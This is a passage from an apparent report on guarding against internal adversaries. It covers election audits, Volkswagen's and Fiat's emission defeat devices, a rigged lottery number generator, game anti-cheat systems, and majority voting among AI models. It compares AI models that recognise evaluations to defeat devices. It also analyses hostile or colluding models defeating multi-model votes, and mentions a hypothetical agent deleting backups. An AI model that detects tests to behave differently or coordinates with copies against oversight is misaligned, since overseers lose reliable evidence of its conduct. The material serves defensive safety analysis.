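Seals are a weaker safeguard, because researchers easily defeated them in tests. Shared custody may work better for ballots than for nuclear weapons, because officials can choose two people from rival parties, and someone who wanted to steal the election would struggle to recruit a partner from the other side. Changing paper ballots is also laborious. Giving Alice a 10,000-vote lead in a tied race would mean replacing 5,000 ballots, whereas a single software change could alter votes in every county.

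These are good reasons to prefer paper, but they do not establish how likely it is that the ballots are intact. The 5% limit holds only if the ballots are intact.

### Very close races

A polling audit of a race with 100,000 ballots and a margin of 0.1% would almost certainly become a full hand count. A comparison audit would need at least 6,200 ballots, and more if it found errors in the winner's favour. A narrow margin means more work for officials, but it doesn't make the audit less safe, because the audit continues until the evidence is strong enough or no ballots are left.

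A full hand count may not find the true winner either. Bernhard notes that people make mistakes when they count by hand, and that researchers have hardly examined the assumption that a full hand count gets the winner right. If two candidates are a dozen votes apart, counting errors could exceed the margin.

### The four questions

Rivest describes an adversary who can replace all the software in every voting machine. But Bernhard finds that much of the research leaves threats to the audit itself implicit, although an adversary might find it easier to corrupt the list of ballots than to defeat the audit's statistical methods.

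If the paper record of the votes is trustworthy, the risk limit holds whatever the voting software does. The software reports its results before auditors roll dice to choose which ballots to check, so it cannot count just those ballots correctly and miscount the rest.

Outsiders can watch the sample of ballots being drawn, see those ballots and repeat the calculations. Because they cannot watch every box of ballots from election day onwards, they also have to rely on custody records and on the rival parties watching each other.

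Colorado's secretary of state sets and publishes the risk limit, so an accountable official has stated how much risk remains from miscounting. Nobody publishes a similar figure for breaks in the chain of custody or misprinted ballots.

Colorado and Texas both require these audits by law, which is further evidence that some fields require assurance against an internal adversary. The audits work even when every machine runs the same hostile program, whereas a vote among flight computers would fail if they all did. But auditors have to know what harm to look for, and they look only for a wrong winner. They could miss a program that revealed how people had voted, or one that changed the result of a school board election that nobody audited.

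Voting machines may have altered votes even in a race that passes its audit. If they moved 1% of all votes from Bob to Alice and she won by a reported 10 points, a sample of 61 ballots would include none of the altered votes about 54% of the time. The audit would still be right to confirm her victory, since she would have won by eight points anyway. But the same software could change the winner of a later, closer race, so Colorado repeats the audit after every statewide election.

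## Products programmed to recognise the test: diesel cars and a lottery

Rivest noted that hostile voting software might recognise when somebody is testing it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and changed how the car behaved until the test was over. Regulators call such a function a defeat device, and they took years to discover Volkswagen's.

In an official emissions test, technicians put the car on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still, and drive it through a published schedule of speeds. The US schedule FTP-75 lasts about 31 minutes and covers 11 miles. Publishing the details lets any laboratory repeat the test fairly, but it also shows manufacturers exactly what to look for. The EU used only one schedule when the scandal broke, and *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) says that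 programming a car to recognise it is trivial.

Volkswagen had a commercial reason to cheat. Feeding some of a diesel engine's exhaust back into the engine reduces emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx) but produces more soot, which wears out the soot filter. According to a lawsuit by New York's attorney general, the filter would last only 50,000 miles under normal load, but the rules required it to last 120,000.

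### How the software ruled out a test

*How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) explained how the device worked, using the engine computer's code and technical documents. A defeat device has one part that checks whether conditions rule out a test and another that changes how the engine runs when they do. The check can be crude, as long as it never mistakes a test for ordinary driving. In the early 1990s, General Motors sold Cadillacs that burned a richer fuel mixture, and broke carbon monoxide limits, whenever the air conditioning was on, because laboratories tested cars with it off. The company paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

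Volkswagen's check was much more elaborate. When the engine started, the software checked that the temperatures and air pressure were within certain limits. It then compared the distance the car had covered with several stored profiles, most of which followed official test schedules. Each profile k had a lower limit L and an upper limit U for the distance at each moment. With d(s) for the distance covered by time s, the engine stayed in its clean mode at time t only if at least one profile satisfied:

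L_k(s) ≤ d(s) ≤ U_k(s) for every s up to t

Once the car had gone outside every profile, the software switched to its road mode, in which the car polluted more. A few other conditions, such as the number of engine revolutions since the start, could also trigger the switch.

Some later profiles were very loose, and one matched ten different official schedules. Ordinary trips must sometimes have matched it too, which would have kept the engine in clean mode unnecessarily. A car being tested on rollers doesn't need to be steered, so software dated December 2014 added a steering check to the loose profiles. If the driver turned the wheel more than 20 degrees for about a second, the software ruled that profile out.

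### Three cars in California

The evidence against Volkswagen came from a project meant to show how clean diesels could be. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to use cars sold in the United States to convince European lawmakers that low NOx emissions were feasible, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the project's researchers. The ICCT awarded West Virginia University about $69,000 for the work (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

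For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable instruments in three diesel cars and measured the exhaust as they drove. Their five routes included motorways, city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. Two of the cars also went through the standard test in a California government laboratory. The table gives NOx emissions as a multiple of the legal limit.

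| Car | On the road | In the laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 15 to 35 | about 0.5 |
| B | 5 to 20 | about 0.4 |
| C | 1 or less, but about 10 on hills | not tested |

The researchers checked all three cars for fault codes and found none, which suggests that a fault did not cause the results. Cold engines could not explain them either, because the road tests began with the engines warm, when emissions are usually lower. Hard driving was probably part of the reason, since car B met the limit when cruising on flat motorway. But car C met the limit on most routes, so a car could meet it in ordinary driving.

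In their report, Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers or accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned against generalising from three cars. The university later identified the two high-emitting cars as Volkswagens in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015).

Regulators in California and at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) followed up the results. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall in December 2014, the same month as the software with the steering check. On 3 September 2015, nearly 16 months after the university had submitted its report, Volkswagen engineers admitted to using a defeat device. Two weeks later, the EPA formally alleged that four-cylinder Volkswagen and Audi diesels from model years 2009 to 2015 contained software to get around the emissions standards. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen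 Violations*, these cars emitted up to 40 times the NOx limit on the road.

### What the code revealed

The road tests showed that the cars emitted far too much, but not why. Contag and colleagues found the cause by reading the engine software, which they obtained from Volkswagen's website for repair shops and from enthusiasts who modify their cars. They also used leaked documents from Bosch, which made the engine computers. They couldn't be certain the documents were genuine, but key details matched the code.

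In its documents, Bosch called the test-detection function an "acoustic condition". In 2005 it affected only fuel injection. By 2008 it could also affect exhaust recirculation, the soot filter and the injection of urea, which removes NOx. There were no stored profiles in 2006, five in 2007, seven in 2009 and later ten. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch had written the code and that Volkswagen had switched it on by choosing the settings.

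They also wrote a program to search for code that compared a car's distance with a pair of limits. It successfully analysed 924 software images, in less than two minutes each on average, and found potential defeat devices in 406. At least one profile was active in 333. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for engine software to keep checking whether a journey resembles a government test, whereas a manufacturer could blame high emissions alone on steep hills or a bad sensor.

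The Fiat 500X had a simpler device. Its software had one set of rules for "homologation" (official approval) and another for "real driving". The homologation rules could start cleaning out the car's NOx trap only in the first 1,600 seconds (just under 27 minutes) after the engine started. After that, the car cleaned the trap less often. Official tests are short, so the software could rely on a timer instead of detecting the test. Fiat Chrysler had denied in 2016 that its diesels could recognise a laboratory test, and had not acknowledged a defeat device when Contag and colleagues published their findings.

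The researchers' search program looked only for distance profiles, so it would have missed the Fiat device, which they found by hand. Code inspection therefore has a milder version of the problem with testing, because a manufacturer can invent a trick that inspectors don't know to look for.

### Testing on the road

The EU had begun work on road tests before the scandal. ICCT (2014) analysed 15 diesel cars over 6,400 km of driving, using European data that came mostly from members of the group drafting the new rules. EU approval now includes a drive on public roads with portable instruments on board. During this drive, a car may exceed the laboratory limit by a set margin, because portable instruments are less accurate and traffic varies. Authorities also check cars already sold, which makes it riskier for a manufacturer to submit a clean car for approval and then sell a different one.

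In September 2015, the US EPA told manufacturers in writing that it was adding evaluations to look for defeat devices, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*.

Road tests defeat Volkswagen's steering check and make distance profiles much less useful. But approval drives have to follow some rules so that their results can be compared, and software could look for signs of those rules. A manufacturer could also set a timer like Fiat's to run for longer, or exploit the margin allowed over the laboratory limit. If the margin were 50%, a manufacturer could deliberately let its cars emit 1.5 times the limit and still pass.

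Road tests should still reduce the harm, because the more a test resembles ordinary driving, the more often a cheating car must run clean in ordinary use. A manufacturer that had to keep its cars clean for hours on every kind of road would gain little from a defeat device.

It is much harder to establish how many defeat devices remain. ICCT (2020) listed undiscovered defeat devices among the unknowns about vehicle emissions in the United States. Better exhaust treatment could lower average emissions while some manufacturers continued to cheat, so a fall in the average would not settle the question.

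Outsiders usually can't read a manufacturer's code, as *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out, so some researchers have tried to design better tests. They start from the idea that a small change in driving should cause only a small change in emissions. A tester might vary the speeds in the official schedule by up to 15 km/h and shift its timing by up to two seconds. If the emissions differ from the official result by more than an agreed amount, the car fails. *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (2020) reports clear signs of cheating in a car tested this way.

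This approach catches software that depends on an exact match with the official schedule. It could miss a device like Volkswagen's, because a driver who speeds up and slows down by equal amounts covers almost the same distance as before. A manufacturer who knew about the method could also program the car to keep emissions low on any drive close to the official schedule.

Unannounced tests would help, but it is hard to calculate how much. Suppose a defeat device fails to recognise one road test in five. Ten independent tests would then have about an 89% chance of exposing it, since 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89. But the one-in-five figure depends on the manufacturer's skill, and the manufacturer can improve the software. Nuclear inspectors avoid this problem by choosing containers at random.

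### Eddie Tipton's number generator

Eddie Tipton was security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which built random number generators for US lotteries. Fortune's *Lottery probe expands* (2015) reports that 37 states and territories used the generators. Tipton wrote their program and secretly altered it so that he could predict some of the results.

In Wisconsin's Megabucks game, players choose six numbers from 1 to 49. According to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016), an altered file took over the draw only when three conditions held:

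- It was the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year.
- It was a Wednesday or a Saturday.
- The time was after 8 p.m.

The program then calculated the winning numbers from facts such as the machine's name and the game's range of numbers. It affected four of about 314 draws between 29 December 2007 and 29 December 2010.

Looking at the results would not have exposed the fraud. There are 13,983,816 ways to choose six numbers from 49, and a single rigged set looks as random as any other. A tester could have set the clock to each day of the year and run every draw twice, and the rigged dates would presumably have produced the same numbers both times. But only a tester who already suspected a date-based trigger would have thought to do this.

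The association normally sent its code to outside experts to verify before a lottery used it. The experts never received the altered file, so their checks could not have found the fraud. Robert Rhodes, a friend who helped Tipton, told investigators that Tipton had described compiling the code on camera while an outside auditor watched online. Tipton then supposedly substituted a file with the same size and checksum, a short number used to confirm that a file has not changed.

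*State of Iowa v. Eddie Tipton*, a 2017 judgment of the state's supreme court, describes Iowa's other safeguards. Before each draw in the Hot Lotto game, officials flipped a coin to choose between two number generators. This would have been a good defence against one corrupt machine, but was useless if both ran Tipton's program. Colleagues were in the room when he worked on the machines in November 2010, but they relied on his expertise and could not have recognised a wrong step, so they could not act as the second person in a two-person rule. The security camera was also faulty that day and recorded only about one second in every minute.

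### How investigators caught Tipton

Tipton had difficulty collecting the money. In December 2010, somebody bought a ticket in Des Moines that won a $16.5 million Hot Lotto jackpot. Nobody claimed it for almost a year. Then a Canadian man said he was the buyer, but his account did not match the shop's video. He later said he represented an anonymous owner, and lawyers presented the ticket on behalf of a trust in Belize about an hour before the deadline. The lottery refused to pay, and the lawyers withdrew the claim.

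Investigators released the shop's video in October 2014, and six days later an employee of the Maine lottery identified the buyer as Tipton. By then, the association had wiped the two machines from the 2010 draw as a matter of routine. Prosecutors argued that Tipton could have installed self-deleting software during his November visit, and a jury convicted him in 2015 without seeing any rigged code.

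An expert found the altered file on old machines that Wisconsin had kept in locked storage, and reproduced the winning numbers from all four rigged draws. Rhodes had claimed a Megabucks jackpot there in February 2008, from the draw of 29 December 2007, and Iowa investigators had already tried to question him about the Hot Lotto ticket. Tipton confessed in 2017 to rigging draws in five states. He dated the altered program to 2005 or 2006, so the prosecutors had identified the right person, but their theory about the November visit was probably wrong.

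Investigators had an earlier chance to catch him. Rhodes said that Tipton's brother won a Colorado jackpot in 2005 and that the FBI interviewed him about it, but apparently nobody connected the win with the number generator at the time.

### Better odds of detection

Field measurements exposed Volkswagen, and the attempt to claim a prize exposed Tipton. Software could not hide the exhaust leaving the car or remove the need for someone to collect the money. In both cases, code inspection came later and showed how the fraud worked and how far it had spread. Some kinds of harm leave no such trace, which matters for other suspect systems, including AI models that recognise evaluations.

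*The adversary's powers.* US law defined and banned defeat devices long before 2015, and the Cadillac case had shown that manufacturers might use them. But approval still rested on the assumption that a car would behave the same way outside the laboratory as it did in the test. The lottery association gave the author of its software a leading role in its security, which made it unlikely to plan for theft by him. Ontario's gambling regulator, AGCO, is more suspicious. Its *Gaming Device Control Programs* forbids hidden cheat code in gaming machines and provides for independent reviews of the source code.

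Emissions regulators have neither a guarantee that covers every cheating strategy nor a stated probability of catching a defeat device, since their chance of catching one depends on how well its designers anticipated the test. Lotteries could do better cheaply by drawing numbers with dice in public after ticket sales close. If the dice are fair, each Megabucks combination has a 1 in 13,983,816 chance of winning, whatever software the lottery runs. Somebody would still have to check the dice, but that is easier than checking a program. Lotteries are instead replacing machines that draw balls with electronic systems that typically operate behind closed doors, according to the World Lottery Association's *Random chance is the essence of the lottery*.

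Outsiders with a car and portable instruments can measure emissions without trusting the manufacturer. Code inspectors, however, need to receive the code that the product actually runs, and Tipton's auditors did not receive it. A lottery can reduce this risk by keeping its machines and comparing their files with the approved versions after a draw, but Iowa's machines had been wiped.

*The remaining risk.* Emissions regulators publish limits and margins for how much a car may emit, but these don't measure how likely an approved model is to contain a defeat device. In August 2015, after an audit had criticised the association's security, the Iowa Lottery's head of security recommended suspending four games because the lottery could not ensure they were fair. Fox Business' *Memo* reports that the lottery kept selling them. In doing so, it accepted a risk that fell on the players.

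## Anti-cheat design in online games

In online games, customers rig a program that the company wrote honestly, whereas Volkswagen and Eddie Tipton rigged software that other people relied on.

Each player runs a program called the client, which draws the scene and reads the mouse and keyboard. The company runs a server, which connects the players. The company wrote the client, but the player owns the computer it runs on and can alter the client's files, read its memory, or replace it with another program that sends similar messages. The server receives only the messages, so the company has to assume that any client might be hostile. Security researchers call tampering of this kind a "man-at-the-end" attack. The University of Birmingham's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market* points out that the computer's owner is the attacker here and will help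 the attack succeed, whereas a virus has to get past the owner.

*Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024) estimates from web traffic that 80 sites selling cheats had 30,000 to 174,000 customers a month and took in $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year. In shooting games, the most popular products are wallhacks, which show enemies through walls, and aimbots, which aim the gun.

### Letting the server decide

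In one strategy, the server decides everything that matters and sends each player only what that player is allowed to know. The server then acts as a trusted third party, which cryptographers try to do without.

Suppose a character can run at 6.4 metres per second, and the server updates the game 128 times a second. Between updates, the character can move at most:

6.4 / 128 = 0.05 metres

If a hacked client reports that the character has moved 10 metres, the server calculates that this is impossible and leaves the character where it was. Better still, the client can send only the player's key presses and let the server work out the position, so the client has no position to falsify. Chamberlain's *VALORANT Anti-Cheat* says that the server also has final control over movement in Valorant, a shooting game from Riot Games. This defence doesn't depend on how the cheat works, and it would work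 even if every player were cheating.

Wallhacks are harder to stop because they send no false messages. They read enemies' positions from the client's memory, so the server has to withhold the positions of enemies the player can't see. Paul Chamberlain, who led Valorant's anti-cheat work, built a system called Fog of War to do this. His first version drew a straight line from the player's viewpoint to the centre of each enemy and withheld the enemy's position if a wall blocked the line. But an enemy with only a shoulder showing stayed invisible, and others appeared too late because the data took time to arrive.

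The final version divides the map into small blocks and looks up in a table whether one block is visible from another. It also allows for each enemy's speed, so that the client receives the position just before the enemy comes round a corner. The checks took half the server's time in the first prototype but now take less than 2%.

The safety margin leaks some information. If the server looks a tenth of a second ahead, a wallhack can reveal an enemy up to a tenth of a second early, and perhaps earlier where a block is only partly visible. Chamberlain tested the system with wallhacks he wrote himself, and recorded how often servers in real matches sent out each character's position. The records exposed a bug in which one character's ability left an inaudible sound playing, which made the server send that character's position too often.

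### Why aimbots are harder

A game client needs the positions of visible enemies to draw them, so the server can't withhold those positions from an aimbot. The server also can't reject the aimbot's moves, because turning quickly and shooting accurately are both legal. The company can only judge whether a player's aim is too good to be human. *Identify As A Human Does* (2024) argues that the server is a reasonable place to look, because it records every action that affects the game and cheaters have to outperform other players to benefit. However, many newer aimbots imitate human mouse movements.

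Suppose a company gives each player a suspicion score. Honest players average 0 and aimbot users average 3, and both groups vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. Of a million players, 1% use aimbots. The company has to choose a score above which it bans people:

| Ban players above | Aimbot users banned | Honest players banned | Share of bans that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
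| 2 | 8,400 | 22,500 | 73% |
| 3 | 5,000 | 1,300 | 21% |
| 4 | 1,600 | 30 | 2% |

A low threshold bans far more honest players than cheats, while a high one misses most of the cheats. The share of bans that are wrong also depends on how common cheating is. If p is the fraction of players who cheat, d the fraction of cheats the test catches and f the fraction of honest players it flags, that share is:

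(1 − p)f / [pd + (1 − p)f]

If only one player in 1,000 used an aimbot, 73% of bans at a threshold of 3 would be wrong instead of 21%, even though the test would be just as accurate.

Watching players for longer helps separate skill from luck, but an exceptionally talented player will still look suspicious after 100 matches. Cheaters can also turn their aimbots down. If the 10,000 aimbot users averaged 1 instead of 3, a threshold of 4 would catch only about 14 of them. But they would gain less from cheating, so the threshold would still limit the harm.

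Electronic Arts (EA), which publishes the Battlefield series, says in *Raising the Bar* (2026) that its anti-cheat system, Javelin, could ban more players faster but would risk banning honest ones. EA gives a false positive rate below 1% but does not say what it is a percentage of. Javelin covers 57.1 million players, so if it wrongly flagged 1% of honest players, it could ban more than half a million of them. If EA means that fewer than 1% of bans are wrong, the number would be much smaller. Javelin at first banned about 4,000 players a day in the EA game Apex Legends, so fewer than 40 of those daily bans would be wrong.

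A faulty update can also wrongly ban many players at once. *Apex Legends Reverses About 1,000 Incorrect Bans After Anti-Cheat Error* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that an update on 18 November 2026 banned about 1,000 Apex players by mistake and that the developer reversed the bans.

### Searching the player's computer

Many companies also install software on the player's computer to look for cheats. It may compare the game's files with the originals, stop other programs from reading the game's memory, and scan for known cheating tools. It may also record the computer's serial numbers so that a banned player can't simply open a new account.

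Collins and colleagues compared these defences in 11 popular shooting games in late 2023. They wrote 14 tests based on methods that cheat developers discuss in online forums. The tests included altering game files, inserting code into the running game and loading unapproved code into the core of Windows. They ran each test in the game's menu and during play, and recorded whether the anti-cheat software blocked it, crashed the game or banned the account.

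They ranked the games by these results. Separately, they collected prices from 21 cheat-selling sites and spent 37 days monitoring the status pages where sellers report whether their cheats are working. The table shows six of the games. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and software that runs there has full system privileges.

| Game | Strength of defences | Anti-cheat runs in the kernel | Average time cheats were working |
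| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valorant | 1st | Yes, from start-up | 50% |
| Fortnite | 2nd | Yes | 70% |
| Overwatch 2 | 6th | No | 74% |
| Call of Duty: Warzone | 8th | Yes | 72% |
| Counter-Strike 2 | Joint 9th | No | 86% |
| Battlefield 1 | 11th | No | 98% |

Cheats for games with stronger defences cost more (a correlation of 0.95, where 1 is perfect) and worked less of the time (−0.77). A game's popularity had almost no relationship with the price of its cheats. But the researchers found cheats on sale for every game they surveyed, including the one with the strongest defences.

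The study is good evidence that client-side defences make cheating more expensive, but it doesn't measure how many people cheat. It covers only 11 games, and the cheat sellers who run the status pages have an obvious reason to exaggerate. The researchers also left out statistical checks on the server and scans for known cheats, which probably made some games look weaker than they are. Battlefield 1, for instance, came last but relies mainly on server-side checks.

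### The dispute over full system privileges

Companies put anti-cheat software in the kernel because a cheat with higher privileges than the software can hide from it. EA says its anti-cheat system, Javelin, needs this access to detect cheats that run outside the game, and runs only while a protected game is running. Supporters of these systems can also argue that they check the computer unusually thoroughly. In *Watching the Watchers*, Collins, Muench and Chothia (2025) promised to explain why a computer is almost never as secure as when it is running Fortnite.

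Critics mainly object that players have to trust this software completely. It can read or change anything on the computer, including things unrelated to the game. Even if its makers are honest, it may contain a flaw that somebody else can exploit. Cheat developers already get their own code into the kernel by exploiting flawed drivers that Microsoft has approved, and a flawed anti-cheat driver could presumably give criminals the same access.

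Kernel software can also make computers less stable. TechSpot's *Latest Windows 11 update is crashing Battlefield 6* (2026) reports that a Windows update in September 2026 caused crashes in Battlefield 6 and other games that Javelin protects. Homola (2026) complains in *Anti-cheat je nejlepší zeď, jakou kdy někdo kolem Windows postavil* that these systems' dependence on Windows keeps several of the biggest online games off rival machines such as Valve's Steam Machine.

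Riot's anti-cheat software, Vanguard, drew particular criticism because it loaded when the computer started and kept running even when no one was playing. Riot now lets players load it only when needed if their computers pass six security checks, according to Windows Forum's *Windows 11 Anti-Cheat Compared* (2026).

The Birmingham results partly support both sides. The two strongest systems ran in the kernel, but Overwatch 2's system, which did not, beat two that did. Warzone's system had full privileges and still failed every kernel-level test. Kernel access seems to help a company that uses it well, but the benefit is modest compared with the risk of giving a game company control of a computer that also holds bank details and private messages.

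Hardware checks involve a similar compromise. EA requires Battlefield 6 players to have a security chip that helps show whether somebody has tampered with the computer's start-up software. EA relaxed the rule for a while, and its *Battlefield 6* (2026) reports that cheats exploited the change. EA expected another stricter check to affect about 1.24% of active accounts. Most belonged to people evading its anti-cheat system, but some belonged to honest players who had not updated their computers.

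### Counting the cheats that remain

EA estimates the share of Battlefield 6 matches that contain at least one cheat. The figure was 3.41% at the end of September 2026, according to Kicevski (2026), in *Battlefield 6 Javelin Anti-Cheat Blocked 439,945 Cheat Attempts in September*. If cheats were spread evenly across matches, somebody who played 20 matches would have about a 50% chance of meeting one:

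1 − (1 − 0.0341)^20 ≈ 0.50

Cheaters may still be a tiny minority. In matches of 64 players, one cheater in about 1,800 players would produce that figure. At that rate, a test that caught every cheater but also flagged 1% of honest players would flag about 18 honest players for each cheater.

PC Gamer's *Battlefield 6 explains how its Javelin anticheat system works* raises the objection that EA can't count cheaters it never finds. EA responds that it counts suspected as well as confirmed cheaters, using evidence such as player reports that would not justify a ban. That helps, but it still misses cheaters who arouse no suspicion. The estimate can also rise because detection has improved. It rose from 2.38% to 3.60% in January 2026, and EA's *Battlefield 6* (2026) attributes part of the increase to detecting six more "stealth" cheats, which are designed to avoid standing out.

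Chamberlain prefers to judge Valorant's system mainly by whether players trust the game. That makes commercial sense, but trust is a poor measure of cheating because, as Chamberlain says elsewhere, players often can't tell a wallhack from a good guess.

Bans usually come after the cheat has spoiled somebody's match. Some companies delay them so that cheat developers can't work out how the cheat was detected. Kicevski (2026) reports in *Apex Legends' Javelin Anti-Cheat Bans 51% More Cheaters and Speeds Up Enforcement* that some Apex Legends players kept cheating for up to four hours after Javelin had identified them. A new enforcement system has cut the delay to a single match in some cases.

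### What each strategy can guarantee

The threat model for server authority is that every client may send any message and every player may read everything the client receives. Designers of client-side detection usually have to assume a weaker adversary. Collins and colleagues assume that cheats run on an unaltered copy of Windows, because sellers need a product that customers can easily install. This excludes cheats that use extra hardware to read the computer's memory directly. EA has recently had to add defences against such cheats.

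Against the stronger adversary, a correctly written server can guarantee that no message will move a character through a wall. It can also ensure that a wallhack reveals only information the server has sent to the client. Client-side detection offers no such guarantee. Any estimate of its probability of catching a cheat would soon be out of date, because cheat developers can test their products against it and adapt.

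The company can check a client's movements without trusting the client. Anti-cheat software, however, runs on the suspect's computer, where a cheat with enough privileges can interfere with it or alter its reports. Players can verify less than the company can. They have to trust the server, and they can't inspect the detection methods or the evidence behind most bans, because publishing those would help cheaters.

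Games are not safety-critical, and their operators publish no safety cases. EA publishes an estimate of how many matches include a cheater, which gives players some idea of the remaining risk, but it doesn't say what rate would be unacceptable. No regulator has to approve anti-cheat defences before a game goes on sale, so these defences are not evidence that any field requires assurance against an internal adversary.

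Server authority counts against the critics' narrowest claim, because it works even if every client is hostile and nobody knows the cheaters' goals. But it enforces only rules that the server can check by its own calculation. It doesn't stop aimbots, so companies can only try to keep the rate of that kind of cheating low.

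## Applying redundancy, paired approval and vetting to AI models

Votes among flight computers and two-person rules for weapons work only if few of the parties are hostile, while a game server's checks don't depend on that condition. Anyone who wants to use voting or two-person rules on AI models therefore needs a reason to believe that few of the models are hostile.

### A vote among AI models

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose treating AI models the way aircraft designers treat flight computers. Instead of trying to make one model trustworthy, a company would run several on the same input and act only when enough of them agree. Four models would tolerate one that lies or malfunctions in any way. Each model would run in isolation, so that a bad one could influence the outcome only through its vote, and engineers would restart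 or replace any model that the others kept outvoting.

deVadoss and Artzt give the example of a self-driving car with five decision modules. If four classify the object ahead as a plastic bag and the fifth classifies it as a person, the car drives on. That is right if the fifth module is faulty, but wrong if it has the only sensor that can detect the person. The car could instead brake whenever any module reports a person, but then a single hostile module could stop it at any time. deVadoss and Artzt leave designers to choose the threshold according to which mistake is worse.

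The scheme needs at least four times the computing power of a single model, which deVadoss and Artzt admit could be impractical for very large models. They also admit that the guarantee fails if one flaw affects more models than the system can tolerate, and that models with the same flawed objective could consistently agree on a bad decision. They recommend using different algorithms, hardware, training data and vendors.

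### When two honest answers differ

Healthy flight computers that receive the same input calculate the same output, so a voter can compare numbers. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and two honest models will rarely phrase an answer identically. deVadoss and Artzt suggest that models could first exchange hashes, which are short fingerprints of their answers. But changing a single comma changes the hash completely, so two models that give the same advice in different words would appear to disagree.

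Turning off the randomness does not fully solve this. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026), the same encoder (a program that turns the meaning of a text into a list of numbers) was run in two computing environments. The results matched to within 3.6 × 10⁻⁷, which is close enough for almost any purpose except comparing hashes. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) concludes that forcing AI agents to agree bit for bit is impractical and would restrict them too much.

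Designers can make models' answers easy to compare by having the models choose from a short list, such as "approve" or "reject". For longer responses, *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) proposes having one group of agents write the answers and another group score them independently. This method requires enough honest scorers instead of identical answers.

Agreement is also easier when the models can check an answer themselves. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), groups of seven agents solving school maths problems often withstood more hostile members than the classical limit allows, in some cases as many as six. This does not contradict the theorem, because a lieutenant in the generals problem can learn the commander's order only from messages, whereas an agent can solve a maths problem itself. In the cases with six hostile agents,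 success meant that the one honest agent kept its answer when the others lied. It might do worse on a question it could not check, such as whether a new drug is safe. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) likewise reports success on tasks with objectively verifiable answers.

Language models can be bad at reaching agreement even when all of them are honest. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a starting number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of those numbers. No agent had any reason to prefer a particular number, yet only 41.6% of 600 runs without a hostile agent ended in valid agreement. The larger of the two models tested reached valid agreement in 75.4% of runs when its instructions did not mention hostile agents, but in 59.1% when they included a warning that there might be some. Adding hostile agents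 made agreement rarer still, mostly because the group ran out of time rather than settling on a bad number.

These models were small and much weaker than today's best. A designer could also have ordinary software run the discussion instead, passing the messages and counting the votes, and use the models only to produce answers.

Even perfect agreement among machines does not make an action safe. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that has to free disk space, misunderstands a folder called "active" and deletes a database's only usable backups. A consensus protocol would carry out the deletion on every machine.

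### Four models, or one model four times

The Byzantine theorems also require a limit on the number of hostile parties. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, objects that the number of hostile AI agents is neither fixed nor known, since one compromised agent can corrupt others. Some designers assume there are no hostile agents. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats models' errors as "incorrect but not adversarial", so it needs only three agents to tolerate one bad answer. This design may be sensible for reducing ordinary mistakes, but it offers no assurance against a model that lies.

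Suppose that each of four models has a 1% chance of being hostile, and that these chances are independent. Four models can tolerate one traitor, so the vote is unsafe if two or more are hostile. The chance of this is:

1 − 0.99⁴ − (4 × 0.01 × 0.99³) ≈ 0.0006

If the four models' aims are independent, the chance that the vote is unsafe is about 0.06%, or one-seventeenth of the risk of relying on one model. If all four are copies of one model, and so share its aims, the chance is 1%, and the three extra copies don't reduce the risk.

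Models from different companies would presumably fall somewhere in between. Suppose a common cause, such as something in their shared training data, sometimes makes every model hostile, and otherwise each model is hostile or honest independently of the others. The table keeps each model's overall chance of being hostile at 1% and varies how much of that chance comes from the common cause.

| Share of the 1% due to a common cause | Four models: two or more hostile | Seven models: three or more hostile |
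| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.06% | 0.003% |
| One tenth | 0.15% | 0.10% |
| Half | 0.51% | 0.50% |
| All (copies of one model) | 1% | 1% |

If the models are independent, going from four to seven reduces the risk about 17-fold. If only a tenth of the risk is shared, the same change reduces it by less than a third, and adding more models could never bring it below 0.1%. A safety case that relied on voting would therefore mostly be an argument about common causes of failure. Aircraft designers have the same difficulty with common-mode failures, but they at least have records of how often hardware breaks.

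The independent case may slightly overstate the risk, because two hostile models with different aims might not cooperate. Copies of one model would have the same aim and could probably predict each other's votes without communicating.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Nobody has measured how often different models turn out hostile together, but several groups have measured how often they are wrong together.

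*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both had answered incorrectly. On Helm, a public leaderboard run by Stanford, pairs drawn from 71 models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random guessing would have produced a match a third of the time. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

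One pair in the study was a Google model and a model from the company Writer. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A customer who bought both to get independent answers would have got something close to two copies of the same model.

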